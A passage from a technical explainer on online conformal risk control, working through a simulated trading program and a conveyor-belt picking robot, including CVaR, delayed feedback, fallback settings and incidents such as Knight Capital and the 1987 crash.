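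Volatility has no such link to the gross loss. The unskilled trader can use her 25% allowance by trading with her whole capital in 7.5% of hours, which gives her account a volatility of 20% × √0.075 = 5.5% a year. If she instead trades every hour with 7.5% of her capital, her gross loss is the same but her volatility is 1.5%, because gains and losses cancel more fully across many small bets than across a few large ones.

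VaR differs from all of these because it sets a threshold and counts how often losses cross it. Program B's 0.50% loss on Tuesday counted as one exceedance. A 5% loss would also have counted as one, but it would have made the gross loss larger.

The gross loss also depends on how often the program measures it. A buy-and-hold investor in the simulated stock has a gross loss of 331% a year when losses are measured hourly, 123% when they are measured daily, and about 5% on average when they are measured yearly. A 25% limit is strict for hourly measurement and loose for yearly measurement, so the number means little unless the interval is stated.

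### Using a different loss

The theorem accepts any bounded loss, so a user could subtract the winnings and limit the average net loss instead. Staying out still gives a loss of zero, so the system is still eventually safe. But every win then adds to the allowance. Suppose a program already trades every hour and has one year of good forecasts. It earns 67%, and together with the 25% allowance this raises λ by 0.92η. If the forecasts then turn bad, the program loses 33% a year, which exceeds the allowance by only about 8.5 percentage points. λ would take nearly eleven years of losses to return to its value before the good year. Limiting the gross loss avoids this, because a winning hour raises λ no more than an hour without a trade does.

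*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that divides money between the S&P 500 and American government bonds. Its loss is the negative of the portfolio's return, so winnings count as negative losses. The program limits *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst days, rather than the average loss over all days. In the main test on market data, these are the worst 15% of days, and the target is 1%. For the invented week, the CVaR over the worst fifth of the days is the loss on the worst day, 0.20% for Program A and 0.50% for Program B.

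Chen and colleagues point out that the conformal controller and ACI cannot control this quantity directly. Both rules work by adding up losses one at a time, but one more large loss can change which days belong to the worst 15%, so CVaR is not a sum of separate daily contributions. Their method gets round this with a second number $c$, an estimate of where the worst days begin, and replaces each day's loss $R_t$ with a charge:

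$$c+\frac{\max(0,\,R_t-c)}{1-\beta}.$$

With β = 0.85 and $c$ = 1%, a day that loses less than 1% has a charge of 1%, and a day that loses 3% has a charge of 1% + 2%/0.15 = 14.3%. For any fixed $c$, the average charge is at least as large as the CVaR, and the best choice of $c$ makes the two equal. The controller's feedback rule keeps the average charge near the target. A second algorithm adjusts $c$ each day so that the average charge is nearly as low as it would be with the best fixed $c$ in hindsight.

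With CVaR, the permitted excess over the target shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T$, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning about rare events. For a user whose main worry is a few terrible days, CVaR seems closer to what she wants than the gross loss, in which ten losses of 0.2% count the same as one loss of 2%.

### What the simulation leaves out

Trading costs mainly reduce the profit. With good forecasts, the controller makes about 174 trades a year. If opening and closing a position costs 0.05% of the stake, these trades cost 8.7% a year, about half of the 17% return. The bound on the stated loss still holds, but the loss formula ignores costs, so a trade that gains 0.02% and costs 0.05% counts as a win. The user can correct this by subtracting the cost from each trade's return before computing the loss, which makes the controller trade less.

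The bound holds for any sequence of returns, so it still holds when turbulent hours cluster, as they do in real markets. But if volatility doubles, each hour of trading costs twice as much on average, and the program loses at a rate of about 50% a year instead of 25% until λ comes down. Profit may also fall if λ is high when a turbulent spell begins and low when the market calms down and the forecasts are useful again.

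Under geometric Brownian motion, a fall of more than 2% in one hour should occur only about once in 75,000 trading hours, or more than 40 years. Real returns have *fat tails*, which means that extreme moves are much more common than a normal distribution predicts. These moves can make the bound less meaningful because the recorded loss stops at the cut-off, so the recorded average can stay on target in a year when the account has lost much more.

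The simulated trader can also buy any amount without moving the price. In a real market, a large purchase pushes the price up and a large sale pushes it down, so the program gets worse prices than it expected. This *price impact* reduces profit and can turn a profitable strategy into a losing one. The bound still holds if the program computes its loss from the prices it actually paid and received. If it uses quoted prices instead, the bound doesn't apply to the actual loss.

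The simulation leaves out positions carried over from one hour to the next, and this is the only omission that could break the bound itself. Every simulated trade ends within the hour, so a program that stops trading has no further losses. A real trader may still hold stock when λ reaches a value at which she should stay out of the market, and she cannot sell while the market is closed overnight. The cautious setting then takes several steps to work, or a price gap at the next opening causes a loss that no setting could have prevented.

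Carried positions also make the loss ambiguous. Suppose a program buys at 100, the price falls to 98 in the first hour and rises to 101 in the second, and the program then sells. This is a gross loss of 2% if counted hour by hour, but a 1% gain with no loss if counted as one trade. Counting whole trades lowers the reported loss and encourages bolder trading, but it records a loss only when the program sells, so a program that held on to its losing positions would report no losses until it sold them.

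## Which loss is bounded in the simulated picking robot

The robot's 5% limit applies to the share of grasps that fail in each period, averaged over all periods, so the share of all grasps that fail can be much higher. A package that slips back onto the belt counts the same as one that breaks on the floor.

### The conveyor-belt experiment

In the simulation of Lekeufack and colleagues, the belt speed λ runs from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). The number of attempted grasps in a period, $n$, comes from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent arrivals. Each attempt fails with a probability proportional to the speed:

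$$n\sim\text{Poisson}(10\sqrt{\lambda}),\qquad d\mid n\sim\text{Binomial}(n,\;0.2\lambda),\qquad \ell=\frac{d}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of failed grasps and $\ell$ is the loss. At full speed the robot attempts ten grasps per period on average, and 20% of them fail. At quarter speed it attempts five, and 5% fail, which is exactly the target. The controller receives only the loss after each period, not these formulas. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 2,000 periods each.

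They compared the controller with two oracles, which are given the formulas, and two learning algorithms, which are not. Oracle-Value picks full speed because it yields the most successful grasps on average. Oracle-Loss picks quarter speed because the expected loss at that speed is 5%.

The learning algorithms are *bandit* algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown average results and receive only the result of the option they chose. The *upper confidence bound* algorithm (UCB) adds a margin of uncertainty to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose quarter speed has averaged 4.7 good grasps over 90 periods, with a margin of 0.3, and a speed of 0.9 has averaged 7.5 over four periods, with a margin of 2. UCB compares 5.0 with 9.5 and picks the faster speed. The margin shrinks as an option accumulates trials, so UCB gradually stops trying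 poor options. The *lower confidence bound* algorithm (LCB) is for a quantity that should be small, here loss. It subtracts the margin from each speed's average loss and picks the speed with the lowest result.

The controller performed as well as Oracle-Loss. It kept its average loss within the 5% limit and made many successful grasps. Both bandit algorithms exceeded the limit. UCB made more successful grasps than the controller, while LCB learned too slowly to reduce its average loss during the run.

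The comparison with UCB is a little unfair because UCB isn't given the loss limit. It seeks the highest reward, which is at full speed, where 20% of grasps fail. LCB seeks the speed with the fewest failures and would presumably settle at a very low speed in a long enough run. But it first has to try the fast speeds, and if it tried all speeds equally often, its average loss would be 10%. The controller avoids this search because it is built on the assumption that slower is safer. A fairer comparison would be with an algorithm that seeks high reward under a constraint, such as those in *Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization*.

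Whether the average loss ends just above or below 5% depends on the starting speed. With a step size of 0.1 and a final speed near 0.25, the average loss is about 4.9% for a run that starts from a standstill and about 5.1% for one that starts at half speed. Starting from a standstill reduces output somewhat because the belt takes about 35 periods to reach half its final speed. With a step size of 0.01, this takes about 350 periods, a noticeable part of the run.

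### What the limit costs in throughput

The average number of good grasps per period is $10\sqrt{\lambda}\,(1-0.2\lambda)$, so we can easily calculate how much different limits would reduce that number at a constant speed.

| Limit on failures | Belt speed | Attempts per period | Failed grasps | Good grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 2.24 | 0.02 | 2.21 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 3.16 | 0.06 | 3.10 |
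| 5% | 0.25 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 7.07 | 0.71 | 6.36 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

The 5% limit reduces good grasps from 8 to 4.75 per period, a loss of about 41%, and failures from 2 to 0.25 per period. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a failure costs. If each failure costs as much as $c$ good grasps earn, the most profitable speed, as a fraction of full speed, is $5/(3(1+c))$, or full speed if that number is above 1. Quarter speed is therefore best when a failure costs as much as 5.7 good grasps earn. If a failure costs less than two thirds of what a good grasp earns, the factory would profit most by ignoring the limit and running the belt at full speed.

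*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that stows goods on fabric shelves and makes this trade-off differently. Its planner estimates how likely each action is to succeed and how long it will take, then chooses the action with the highest expected number of items stowed per hour. In a test on 922 shelf units, a version with learned estimates stowed 326 items an hour, compared with 308 for one with simpler rules. The planner takes more risk when the robot has stowed few items, whereas a conformal controller takes less risk after failures.

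### Five per cent of what?

Suppose the belt alternates between speeds of 0.05 and 0.45. The failure probabilities are 1% and 9%, so the loss averages 5% and the robot meets its target. But the robot attempts three times as many grasps in the fast periods (6.7, compared with 2.2), so the share of all grasps that fail is (1% + 3 × 9%)/4 = 7.0%.

The overall share is an average of the same losses, but weighted by the number of attempts:

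$$\frac{\sum_t d_t}{\sum_t n_t}=\frac{\sum_t n_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t n_t}.$$

The share of all grasps that fail exceeds the average of the per-minute losses whenever busy minutes have higher losses, as happens when the belt runs faster. It can also be lower. If one of two attempts fails in a quiet minute and none of 98 fails in a busy one, the average loss is 25%, although only 1% of the grasps failed.

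The difference is probably small in the simulation. With a step size of 0.1, the speed typically stays within about 0.06 of its average, and the overall failure share is about 5.1%. A larger step size makes the speed vary more and increases the difference.

Periods without items cause a bigger problem. Their loss is 0/0, so the factory must decide how to treat them. At quarter speed only about 13 of 2,000 periods are empty, but at a speed of 0.01 more than a third are, and all of them are when the belt is stopped. If an empty period counts as a loss of zero, a stopped belt counts as safe and λ rises until the belt starts again. If it counts as a total failure, a stopped belt has the highest possible loss and λ falls forever. If the program skips empty periods, λ doesn't change and a stopped belt never restarts.

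Zero is therefore the natural choice, and it is also the one that makes the theorem apply. The cautious setting has to be safe in every possible sequence of events, and no moving belt is. Even at quarter speed, there are about four periods in a typical run in which the robot attempts at least one grasp and every attempt fails, mostly because there was only one. Slowing the belt doesn't rule them out. At a speed of 0.1 there are five or six, because periods with only one or two attempts become more common, and at 0.01 there are still one or two. Waiting for several periods doesn't help either, since several bad ones can follow each other by chance. Only a stopped belt can never exceed the limit. (In the simulation the controller hardly needs this protection, because at any speed below 0.25 the expected loss is under the target and λ tends to rise.)

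But with this convention, idle periods offset failed grasps in the average loss. If a robot fails at half its grasps at every speed, the controller runs the belt in about one period in ten, and the average loss is 5%. Even the robot in the earlier example, which failed at every grasp, meets the 5% target.

### Counting failures per item

To limit the overall share of failed grasps, a factory can update λ after every grasp instead of every period, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The proof stays the same except that $t$ counts grasps. With a starting speed of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the number of failures can exceed 5% of all grasps by at most six.

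If λ reaches zero, the belt stops and never restarts, because without more grasps nothing raises λ. The guarantee still holds, but the robot stays idle. To avoid this, the fallback has to process items instead of stopping the belt. For example, the factory could divert items to a human picker and count each of her successes as a loss of zero. The limit would then apply to the robot and the human together, and the proof would hold only if she were reliable in the worst case, with, say, no more than one failure in any 20 consecutive items.

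If the belt speed can change only once per period, the program can use the update

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\varepsilon n_t-d_t).$$

Summing these updates bounds total failures relative to total attempts. The proof then requires a maximum number of attempts per period, because otherwise a single period could lower λ by any amount. A real robot arm can make only a limited number of attempts in a period, but a Poisson count has no maximum. This version has the same restarting problem, since a period with no attempts leaves λ unchanged.

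A third option is to limit the number of failures per period to, say, 0.25. In the simulation this gives the same quarter speed. An empty period then has zero failures without a special convention, and the proof again needs only a maximum count. The limit makes sense if each failure takes up a worker's time, but it allows a high failure share when few items arrive.

### Does a slower belt fail less?

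The simulation assumes that failures rise steadily with speed. *SWEEP-Bench* (Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested this for eight learned robot policies on 80 simulated conveyor tasks at 13 belt speeds. Most of the policies were *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Six of the eight succeeded most often at intermediate speeds and less often as the belt got slower or faster.

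The policies had learned the average timing of their training demonstrations, so they reached too early on a slow belt and too late on a fast one. In a hand-labelled sample from these six policies, 48% of attempts at the slowest speed failed because the robot acted before the object arrived, and 69% at the fastest speed failed because it acted after the object had passed.

With such a policy, the controller could slow the belt after a few failures, cause more failures by doing so, and end up keeping the belt mostly stopped, even though a faster belt would have worked better. The average loss would still stay within the bound, but throughput would collapse. This may be easy to fix, since a program that sets the belt speed can also pass it to the policy. When Honda and colleagues gave the true speed to four of the policies, all four improved, and on a real conveyor one policy's score rose from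 31 to 80.

On another physical belt, failures did rise with speed. *ForeTime-VLA* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 attempts with each of two policies at each of three speeds. The new policy failed 11 times at slow speed, 16 at medium and 19 at fast, while the standard policy it was built from failed 17, 22 and 28 times. This trend matches the simulation, but even the lowest failure rate was 37%. A conformal controller with a 5% target would keep the robot idle most of the time under either policy.

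### Failure rates in working systems

Robots in warehouses and factories do much better, and some already miss fewer than 5% of picks. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, report two million picks in test cells that resemble Amazon's package-sorting operations. The robot missed 2.23% of packages with the existing method and 1.80% with an improved one. However, the improved method slightly increased how often the robot picked up several packages at once, from 0.84% to 0.89%. A controller that counts only missed picks would not detect this increase. In a further 4.5% of cases, the program found no feasible pick. If these categories don't overlap, the improved robot has a problem in about 7% of cases, so it meets a 5% limit on missed picks but not one on all problems.

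The failure rate also depends on the kind of item. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Amazon robots that pick loose products instead of packages. The robots failed on about 8% of picks. The rate was about 19% when they chose picks at random, which made them try partly hidden items more often.

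*Pickalo* (2026) reports that more than 96% of attempted grasps succeeded in a test of picking industrial parts from a bin. This rate excludes cases in which the program found no safe grasp and made no attempt. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that inserted and soldered cables in 108 electric motors during a production run of about five hours. Two of 324 operations (0.6%) failed. With so few failures, the true rate could be around 2%, still well under 5%. The robot was about 13% slower than an experienced worker.

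So 5% is a realistic target for some tasks, but it may be far too loose in practice. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, quotes the head of Nomagic, a maker of warehouse robots, who calls 99.9% reliability "the cost of being allowed in the building". The company says that its learned models don't reach this level alone and that older software catches their errors. These are a vendor's claims, and "reliability" may count a failed grasp as a success if the robot recovers by itself. At 300 grasps an hour, a 5% failure rate means 15 failures an hour, while 0.1% means about one every three hours. In the simulation, a 0.1% limit would need a speed of 0.005 and leave about 0.7 good grasps per period. A factory with that requirement needs a better gripper or a way to recover from failures rather than a slower belt.

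None of these production figures shows how failures change with belt speed. In the Amazon test cells, for example, the belt stands still while the robot picks.

### Damage, deadlines and injury

Wang and colleagues explain why some failures are worse than others. If an item stays where it was, the robot can try again, but a person may need to remove an item that falls on the floor. Picking several items at once causes errors later in the process, and someone has to replace damaged items. The robot can also fail after a good grasp. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes bags that the robot picked up but failed to insert fully into their box.

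Of 100,000 attempts by Amazon's stowing robot in a working warehouse, 9.31% were unproductive but harmless, 3.77% dropped an item on the floor, 0.82% had other defects and 0.24% damaged something. Hudson and colleagues say damage has to stay very low for the system to be commercially viable. They expect even a mature version to make some unproductive attempts, and aim for about 3%.

A factory can account for such differences by weighting each failure in the loss by its cost. Suppose an unproductive attempt costs 1 unit, a drop 10 and a damaged item 100. Leaving out the other defects, the stowing robot's average cost is 0.093 + 0.377 + 0.244 = 0.71 units per attempt. Damage accounts for about a third of this, although it occurs in only about one attempt in 400. The theorem still applies if the cost per period has a known maximum $B$ and a stopped belt costs nothing. The total cost then exceeds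 its allowance by at most $\lambda_1/\eta+B$. If an item can cost more than $B$, the theorem does not limit the part above $B$.

The theorem doesn't apply if missed deadlines count as a loss, because slowing the belt may then increase the loss and stopping it is no longer safe. An order of 1,000 items takes about 125 periods at full speed and 211 at quarter speed, and it never finishes if the belt stops. The factory would have to set a minimum throughput separately and accept that it may conflict with the limit on losses.

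The 5% limit is a quality target and does not protect people from injury. If the robot hit someone during a successful grasp, the recorded loss would be zero. Even if the program counted an injury as a loss of 1, then 19 periods without any loss would bring the average back to 5% and the belt back to its earlier speed, which would be unacceptable as a safety rule. People have to be protected by measures that work before contact, such as protective stops and minimum distances. Even for goods, the controller slows the belt only after a failure, whereas a warning learned from past grasps could stop a bad one before it happens.

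## The assumptions that remain: a fallback, a bounded loss and prompt feedback

The long-run bound needs a cautious setting that always works, a loss with a known maximum, and a program that learns each loss before its next decision. The simulated trader and belt meet these conditions because of how their designers set them up. Lekeufack and colleagues warn that a safe decision may not exist elsewhere, and that establishing one takes knowledge of the particular field.

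### A position that the program cannot sell

Staying out costs nothing in the trading simulation, but a real program may still own shares when the market closes. Suppose it has borrowed as much as its own capital and holds shares worth twice that amount. If bad news arrives overnight and the shares open 15% lower, the program loses 30% of its capital, more than its 25% limit for the whole year. No value of λ can prevent this loss once the market has closed.

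The rule then reacts strongly, but too late. With a step size of 1, the loss lowers λ by 0.30. If λ had settled at 0.075, the level for a trader without skill, it falls to −0.225. It then rises by 0.25 a year while the program stays out, so the program does not trade again for almost eleven months.

The theorem allows the cautious setting K steps to take effect, but a larger K doesn't help much here. A 30% loss averages out to the hourly target only over about 2,100 hours, and with a K that large the bound is useless. It works better to account for the leftover position separately. Let $B$ be the largest loss in any single step, counting a night as one step, and let $G$ be the most that leftover positions can lose after λ has entered the cautious range. λ then falls at most $\eta(B+G)$ below the level at which trading stops, and if that level is zero, the bookkeeping identity gives

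$$\text{gross loss over } T \text{ hours}\;\le\;\varepsilon T+\frac{\lambda_1}{\eta}+B+G.$$

$G$ appears only once because the program cannot open a new position until λ has climbed back. With a starting value of 0.1, a step size of 1, a 30% overnight gap and another 2% lost while selling the next morning, the limit for the first year is 25% + 10% + 30% + 2% = 67%. The limit was 37% for a program that holds nothing overnight and loses at most 2% in an hour.

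The guarantee is weaker but still holds, as long as someone can put a number on $B$ and $G$. The simplest way to do this is to limit the size of the position. A program that never keeps more than half its capital invested overnight loses at most 7.5% in the same gap. It can also buy a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, which limits the loss by contract as long as the option's seller can pay. Selling everything before the close is cheaper but less certain. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day when it has fallen 20%, so this fallback may be unavailable on the days when the program needs it.

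### October 1987 and Knight Capital

The crash of October 1987 tested *portfolio insurance*, a rule whose fallback was to sell. Pension funds and other large investors used it to try to keep their portfolios above a minimum value, the floor. Their programs sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, as the market fell and bought them back as it rose.

In a simple version of the strategy, an investor holds shares worth five times her cushion, the difference between her account's value and the floor. With an account of 100 and a floor of 90, the cushion is 10 and she holds 50 in shares. If the market falls by 10%, she loses 5, her cushion shrinks to 5, and she has to reduce her shares from 45 to 25. The floor holds if the market never falls by more than 20% between consecutive trades, because a 20% fall uses up the whole cushion.

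On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. An investor who didn't manage to trade that day would have lost 11.3 and ended below her floor, at 88.7. Most could trade, but only at bad prices. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, in its report of January 1988, put the shares under portfolio insurance at $60 billion to $90 billion. After the falls of the previous week, the formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening. On Monday, the futures they relied on fell by about 29%, further than the shares themselves. (Economists still dispute how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash, since markets in countries that hardly used it also fell sharply.)

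Each investor's plan was reasonable if she was the only one selling. The conformal controller has the same weakness when many firms hold similar positions and use similar rules, because a shared loss lowers λ at all of them and they sell at the same time. The theorem holds however other traders react, as long as the cautious setting stays safe, but a rush to sell violates that condition. Firms can reduce the danger by borrowing less and keeping positions small relative to normal trading volume, but no firm controls how much the others hold.

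Knight Capital, an American broker, lost money through a faulty software installation that no decision rule would have corrected. According to an October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. On 1 August 2012, orders intended for the new code reactivated an obsolete function on the eighth server. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

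Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where these positions piled up, but had not connected it to any automatic control. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made it worse. Setting λ to zero would not have helped, because the faulty router was sending orders that no decision rule had generated. The better protection is a separate program between the router and the exchange that adds up the orders and blocks any more once the total reaches a fixed amount.

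### Stopping a belt, and stopping near a person

Stopping the belt is a good fallback for parcels, but not for trays of bread in an oven, because if it stops with ten minutes' worth of trays inside, they all burn. The factory should instead stop loading new trays and keep the belt running until the oven is empty. If everything already inside may still fail, this can add as much as ten minutes of total failure, which is counted in the same way as the overnight position. In the earlier belt example (starting speed 0.5, step size 0.1), the permitted excess rises from 6 to 16 minutes of total failure, and the bound after 2,000 minutes rises from 5.3% to 5.8%.

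For people near a robot, the relevant quantity is distance. *Speed-and-separation monitoring* is a safety function that measures how far away the nearest person is and stops the robot before she can reach it. Suppose she walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while it moves towards her at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. The distance they need is

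$$\underbrace{1.6\times(0.1+0.4)}_{\text{person}}+\underbrace{1\times0.1}_{\text{robot, reacting}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\times1\times0.4}_{\text{robot, braking}}=0.8+0.1+0.2=1.1\text{ m}.$$

Designers then add margins for sensor error and for an arm that reaches ahead of the body, which together can add most of a metre. If the robot moves twice as fast with the same brakes, it takes 0.8 seconds to stop and the distance grows to 2.4 metres.

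The person's movement accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1 metres, so the stop has to begin well before she is close. A conformal controller that updates once a minute can't trigger it in time, since she walks 96 metres between updates. Faster updates would not be enough, because the controller slows down only after a loss. The monitor therefore has to work independently of λ and override it.

A robot may not exactly carry out even a correct command to avoid someone. Huriot and Sibai also tested a robot with perfect knowledge of where everyone would walk, and in one scene it was still in collision in about a dozen video frames. They attribute this to tracking errors, because the robot only approximately followed the safe velocity the program chose. They also note that when no motion satisfies the stricter safety constraint, the program could loosen the constraint until some motion does, but this might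 affect the guarantee.

### A fallback that sometimes fails

Many real fallbacks fail in rare cases. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) proves a bound for this case. One of its tests forecasts the returns of Tokyo stocks from those of American stocks, whose trading day has already ended. After many misses, ACI would produce a prediction set that contains every number, which is useless. Tu and Giesecke instead use a set as wide as the largest forecast error among the American stocks at that moment. If the Tokyo stock behaves like one more member of a group of 500, this set misses only about once in 500 times.

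The theorem requires that the fallback's chance of failing, given everything that has happened so far, always stays at least ζ below the target. The expected number of excess misses then grows by at most 1/(8ζ). The theorem covers misses, which count as 0 or 1, but the inequality used to prove it also holds for shares between 0 and 1, so the result should also apply to the belt. Suppose the target is 5% and the expected failure share at the slowest speed never exceeds 3%, whatever happened before. Then ζ is 0.02 and the extra term is about 6 minutes of total failure, which raises the bound after 2,000 minutes from 5.3% to 5.6%. For a bound that holds with 99% probability instead of on average, the extra term is about 29 minutes.

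This seems to be the most useful relaxation for factories, because an engineer can estimate a failure rate of 3% but can't guarantee that a moving belt never fails. It requires an assumption about probabilities that the original theorem doesn't need. A worn gripper that drops 30% of items at every speed violates both this condition and the original one.

### Cutting off large losses

A program can always bound its recorded loss by cutting off large values. If the cut-off is 5% and the account loses 20% in an hour, the program records 5%. The theorem applies to the recorded number, so the average leaves out the other 15%. After two such hours, the program may report a gross loss of 25% for the year when the account has really lost 55%. The actual average loss is the recorded average plus the average amount above the cut-off, which the theorem does not bound.

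A cut-off doesn't always hide harm. In the navigation test of Lekeufack and colleagues, the loss is minus the distance to the nearest person, and they limit it to the size of the video. The limit affects only very large distances, at which nobody is in danger.

Huriot and Sibai instead bound their loss by passing the gap between the robot's safety constraint and the ideal one through the function $\arctan(x)/\pi$, which always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A gap of 1 becomes a loss of 0.25 and a gap of 100 becomes 0.497, so a gap 100 times as large counts only about twice as much. A limit on the average loss doesn't imply a limit on the average gap, although they interpret their bound that way. For example, gaps of 100, −1 and −1 average about 33, but their losses average almost exactly zero.

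The honest alternative is to use the true maximum, which weakens the bound. With a largest possible loss of $B$, the permitted excess is again $\lambda_1/\eta+B$. The user will probably also want a smaller step size, so that one terrible hour doesn't stop trading for months. Suppose she chooses η so that the largest loss lowers λ by 0.05, and starts at λ = 0.1. Then η = 0.05/B, and the permitted excess is

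$$\frac{0.1}{0.05/B}+B=3B.$$

This is 6% of capital if the program can lose at most 2% in an hour, and 90% if it can lose 30%. A short sale has no maximum loss, because a stock can triple overnight. Spreading a 20% loss over four hours at 5% each doesn't avoid this problem, because λ still falls by the same total.

Suppose a factory measures loss as the cost of damage per minute, with a target of €10 and a cut-off of €500. If a dropped battery pack starts a fire that costs €200,000, the controller counts only €500 of it, which uses up 50 minutes of allowance. Offsetting the full cost at €10 a minute would take 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks of continuous running.

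In both cases, it is best to limit the loss physically or by contract before using that limit in the theorem. A trader can hold smaller positions or buy options, and the factory can keep battery packs off the belt.

### Feedback that arrives late

Feedback can arrive late in both trading and manufacturing. A trading program usually knows the price of a trade at once, but it may not learn of borrowing fees or a cancelled trade until after settlement, which normally takes one business day in the United States. Some bonds get a new price only once a day. A factory may not discover a bad solder joint until the final test, hours later.

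Suppose that every loss arrives $d$ steps late. The rule becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\varepsilon-\ell_{t-d}),$$

and λ stays where it is until the first loss arrives. Suppose also that the cautious setting works at once. When λ reaches the cautious range, the decisions that follow cannot push it lower. But one loss from a bolder decision has just brought it there, and up to $d$ more are still on their way. Each can lower λ by at most η, so λ never falls below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}-(d+1)\eta$. By the time the program computes $\lambda_{t+d+1}$, all losses up to step $t$ have arrived, and adding up the updates gives

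$$\frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_t}{t}=\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{t+d+1}}{\eta t}\le\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+d+1}{t}.$$

A delay of $d$ steps therefore adds at most $d$ steps of total failure. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for prediction sets, and the bound holds even if the delay varies from step to step, up to a known maximum. The bounds for the belt that starts at half speed are as follows.

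| Delay | After 2,000 minutes | After 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 minutes | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| 1 hour | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| 8 hours | 29.3% | 9.9% |

For the trader who can lose at most 2% an hour, a delay of one trading day (seven hours) raises the first-year limit from 37% to 51%.

Delayed feedback causes more trouble in practice than the bound suggests. Suppose the gripper breaks while the belt runs at half speed, so that 80% of grasps fail at any speed. With prompt feedback, the belt stops after seven minutes. With an hour's delay, it runs for 67 minutes, and the losses eventually lower λ to about −4.5. The belt then stands still for about 16 hours, even if someone repairs the gripper at once.

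Huriot and Sibai saw a milder effect when they doubled the time between observations. With a step size of 1 and a target of −0.25, the average loss rose from −0.242 to −0.228 and the number of frames in collision from two to three. They did far too few runs to measure the effect, but both changes are in the expected direction.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a different way of handling delay, in which each new setting starts from the one whose outcome has just arrived, not from the latest one. With a delay of five steps, the setting for step 6 depends on step 1, the setting for step 7 on step 2, and so on. The run therefore splits into five separate sequences that each behave like ordinary ACI.

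This makes the analysis easy, but each sequence must recover from a bold start on its own. On the belt, an hour's delay would need 61 sequences, each with an excess of up to 6 minutes of total failure. The bound after 2,000 minutes is 23%, compared with 8.3% for a single sequence. A step size 61 times as large would lower the bound to 8.3%, but one bad minute would then stop its sequence for a very long time. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) splits runs the same way for a program that must request each observation. Its regret bound grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so splitting a run into eight streams doubles the bound.

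El Halabi and Brandt argue that the important quantity in practice is the delay relative to how long old errors remain informative. An hour's delay is short if a gripper wears out over weeks, but long if suction faults come and go within minutes. In their simulations, this ratio explained the performance of the intervals well when the errors themselves faded at a steady rate, but less well when errors of similar size clustered together, as they do in markets.

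### Outcomes that nobody sees

A factory may be unable to follow every item to the final test. Wang and Simeone's program tracks only a few randomly chosen pending outcomes at a time and gives each more weight to make up for the ones it ignores. If it tracks only one, the excess risk shrinks like $\sqrt{d/T}$ instead of $d/T$, where $T$ is the number of decisions. But over 100,000 decisions with delays of up to 60 steps, tracking about seven outcomes gives the same rate as tracking all 61, up to a constant factor.

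The same weighting works for random inspections without delay. Suppose an inspector checks one minute in ten, and the program multiplies the resulting change in λ by ten. The permitted excess for the belt is then 5 + 10 = 15 minutes of total failure, so the bound after 2,000 minutes is 5.75% on average over the inspector's random choices. Tu and Giesecke analyse an approach in which the program leaves λ unchanged in the other nine minutes and doesn't multiply the change by ten. The excess can then reach 60 minutes, and the bound is 8%.

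All of this assumes that the choice of minutes is unrelated to how they went. Tu and Giesecke prove that without such an assumption, the overall failure rate cannot be determined from the data. Suppose a camera records 90% of grasps and 5% of those fail. The overall rate is 4.5% if none of the unrecorded grasps fail and 14.5% if all of them do. Every value in between fits the records equally well, so no algorithm can narrow the range. Their method still worked in tests where the outcome influenced whether the program observed it, but those tests can't rule out the worst case.

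Failures are often not hidden at random. Customers complain about broken items and rarely report intact ones. A camera may miss the transparent bags that are also hardest for the gripper to hold. Tu and Giesecke do allow bad outcomes to be reported sooner than good ones, provided that both are equally likely to be reported within the deadline.

A sensor that misses failures is worse than no sensor, because the controller counts each missed failure as a success. If the sensor catches only half of the failures, the controller keeps the recorded share of failures at 5% while the true share is about 10%. If the sensor breaks and reports only successes, λ rises by 0.005 every minute, and a belt at quarter speed reaches full speed in two and a half hours. A trader has the same problem if she values a bond at last week's price, because her program records no loss and keeps trading while the bond's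 price falls.

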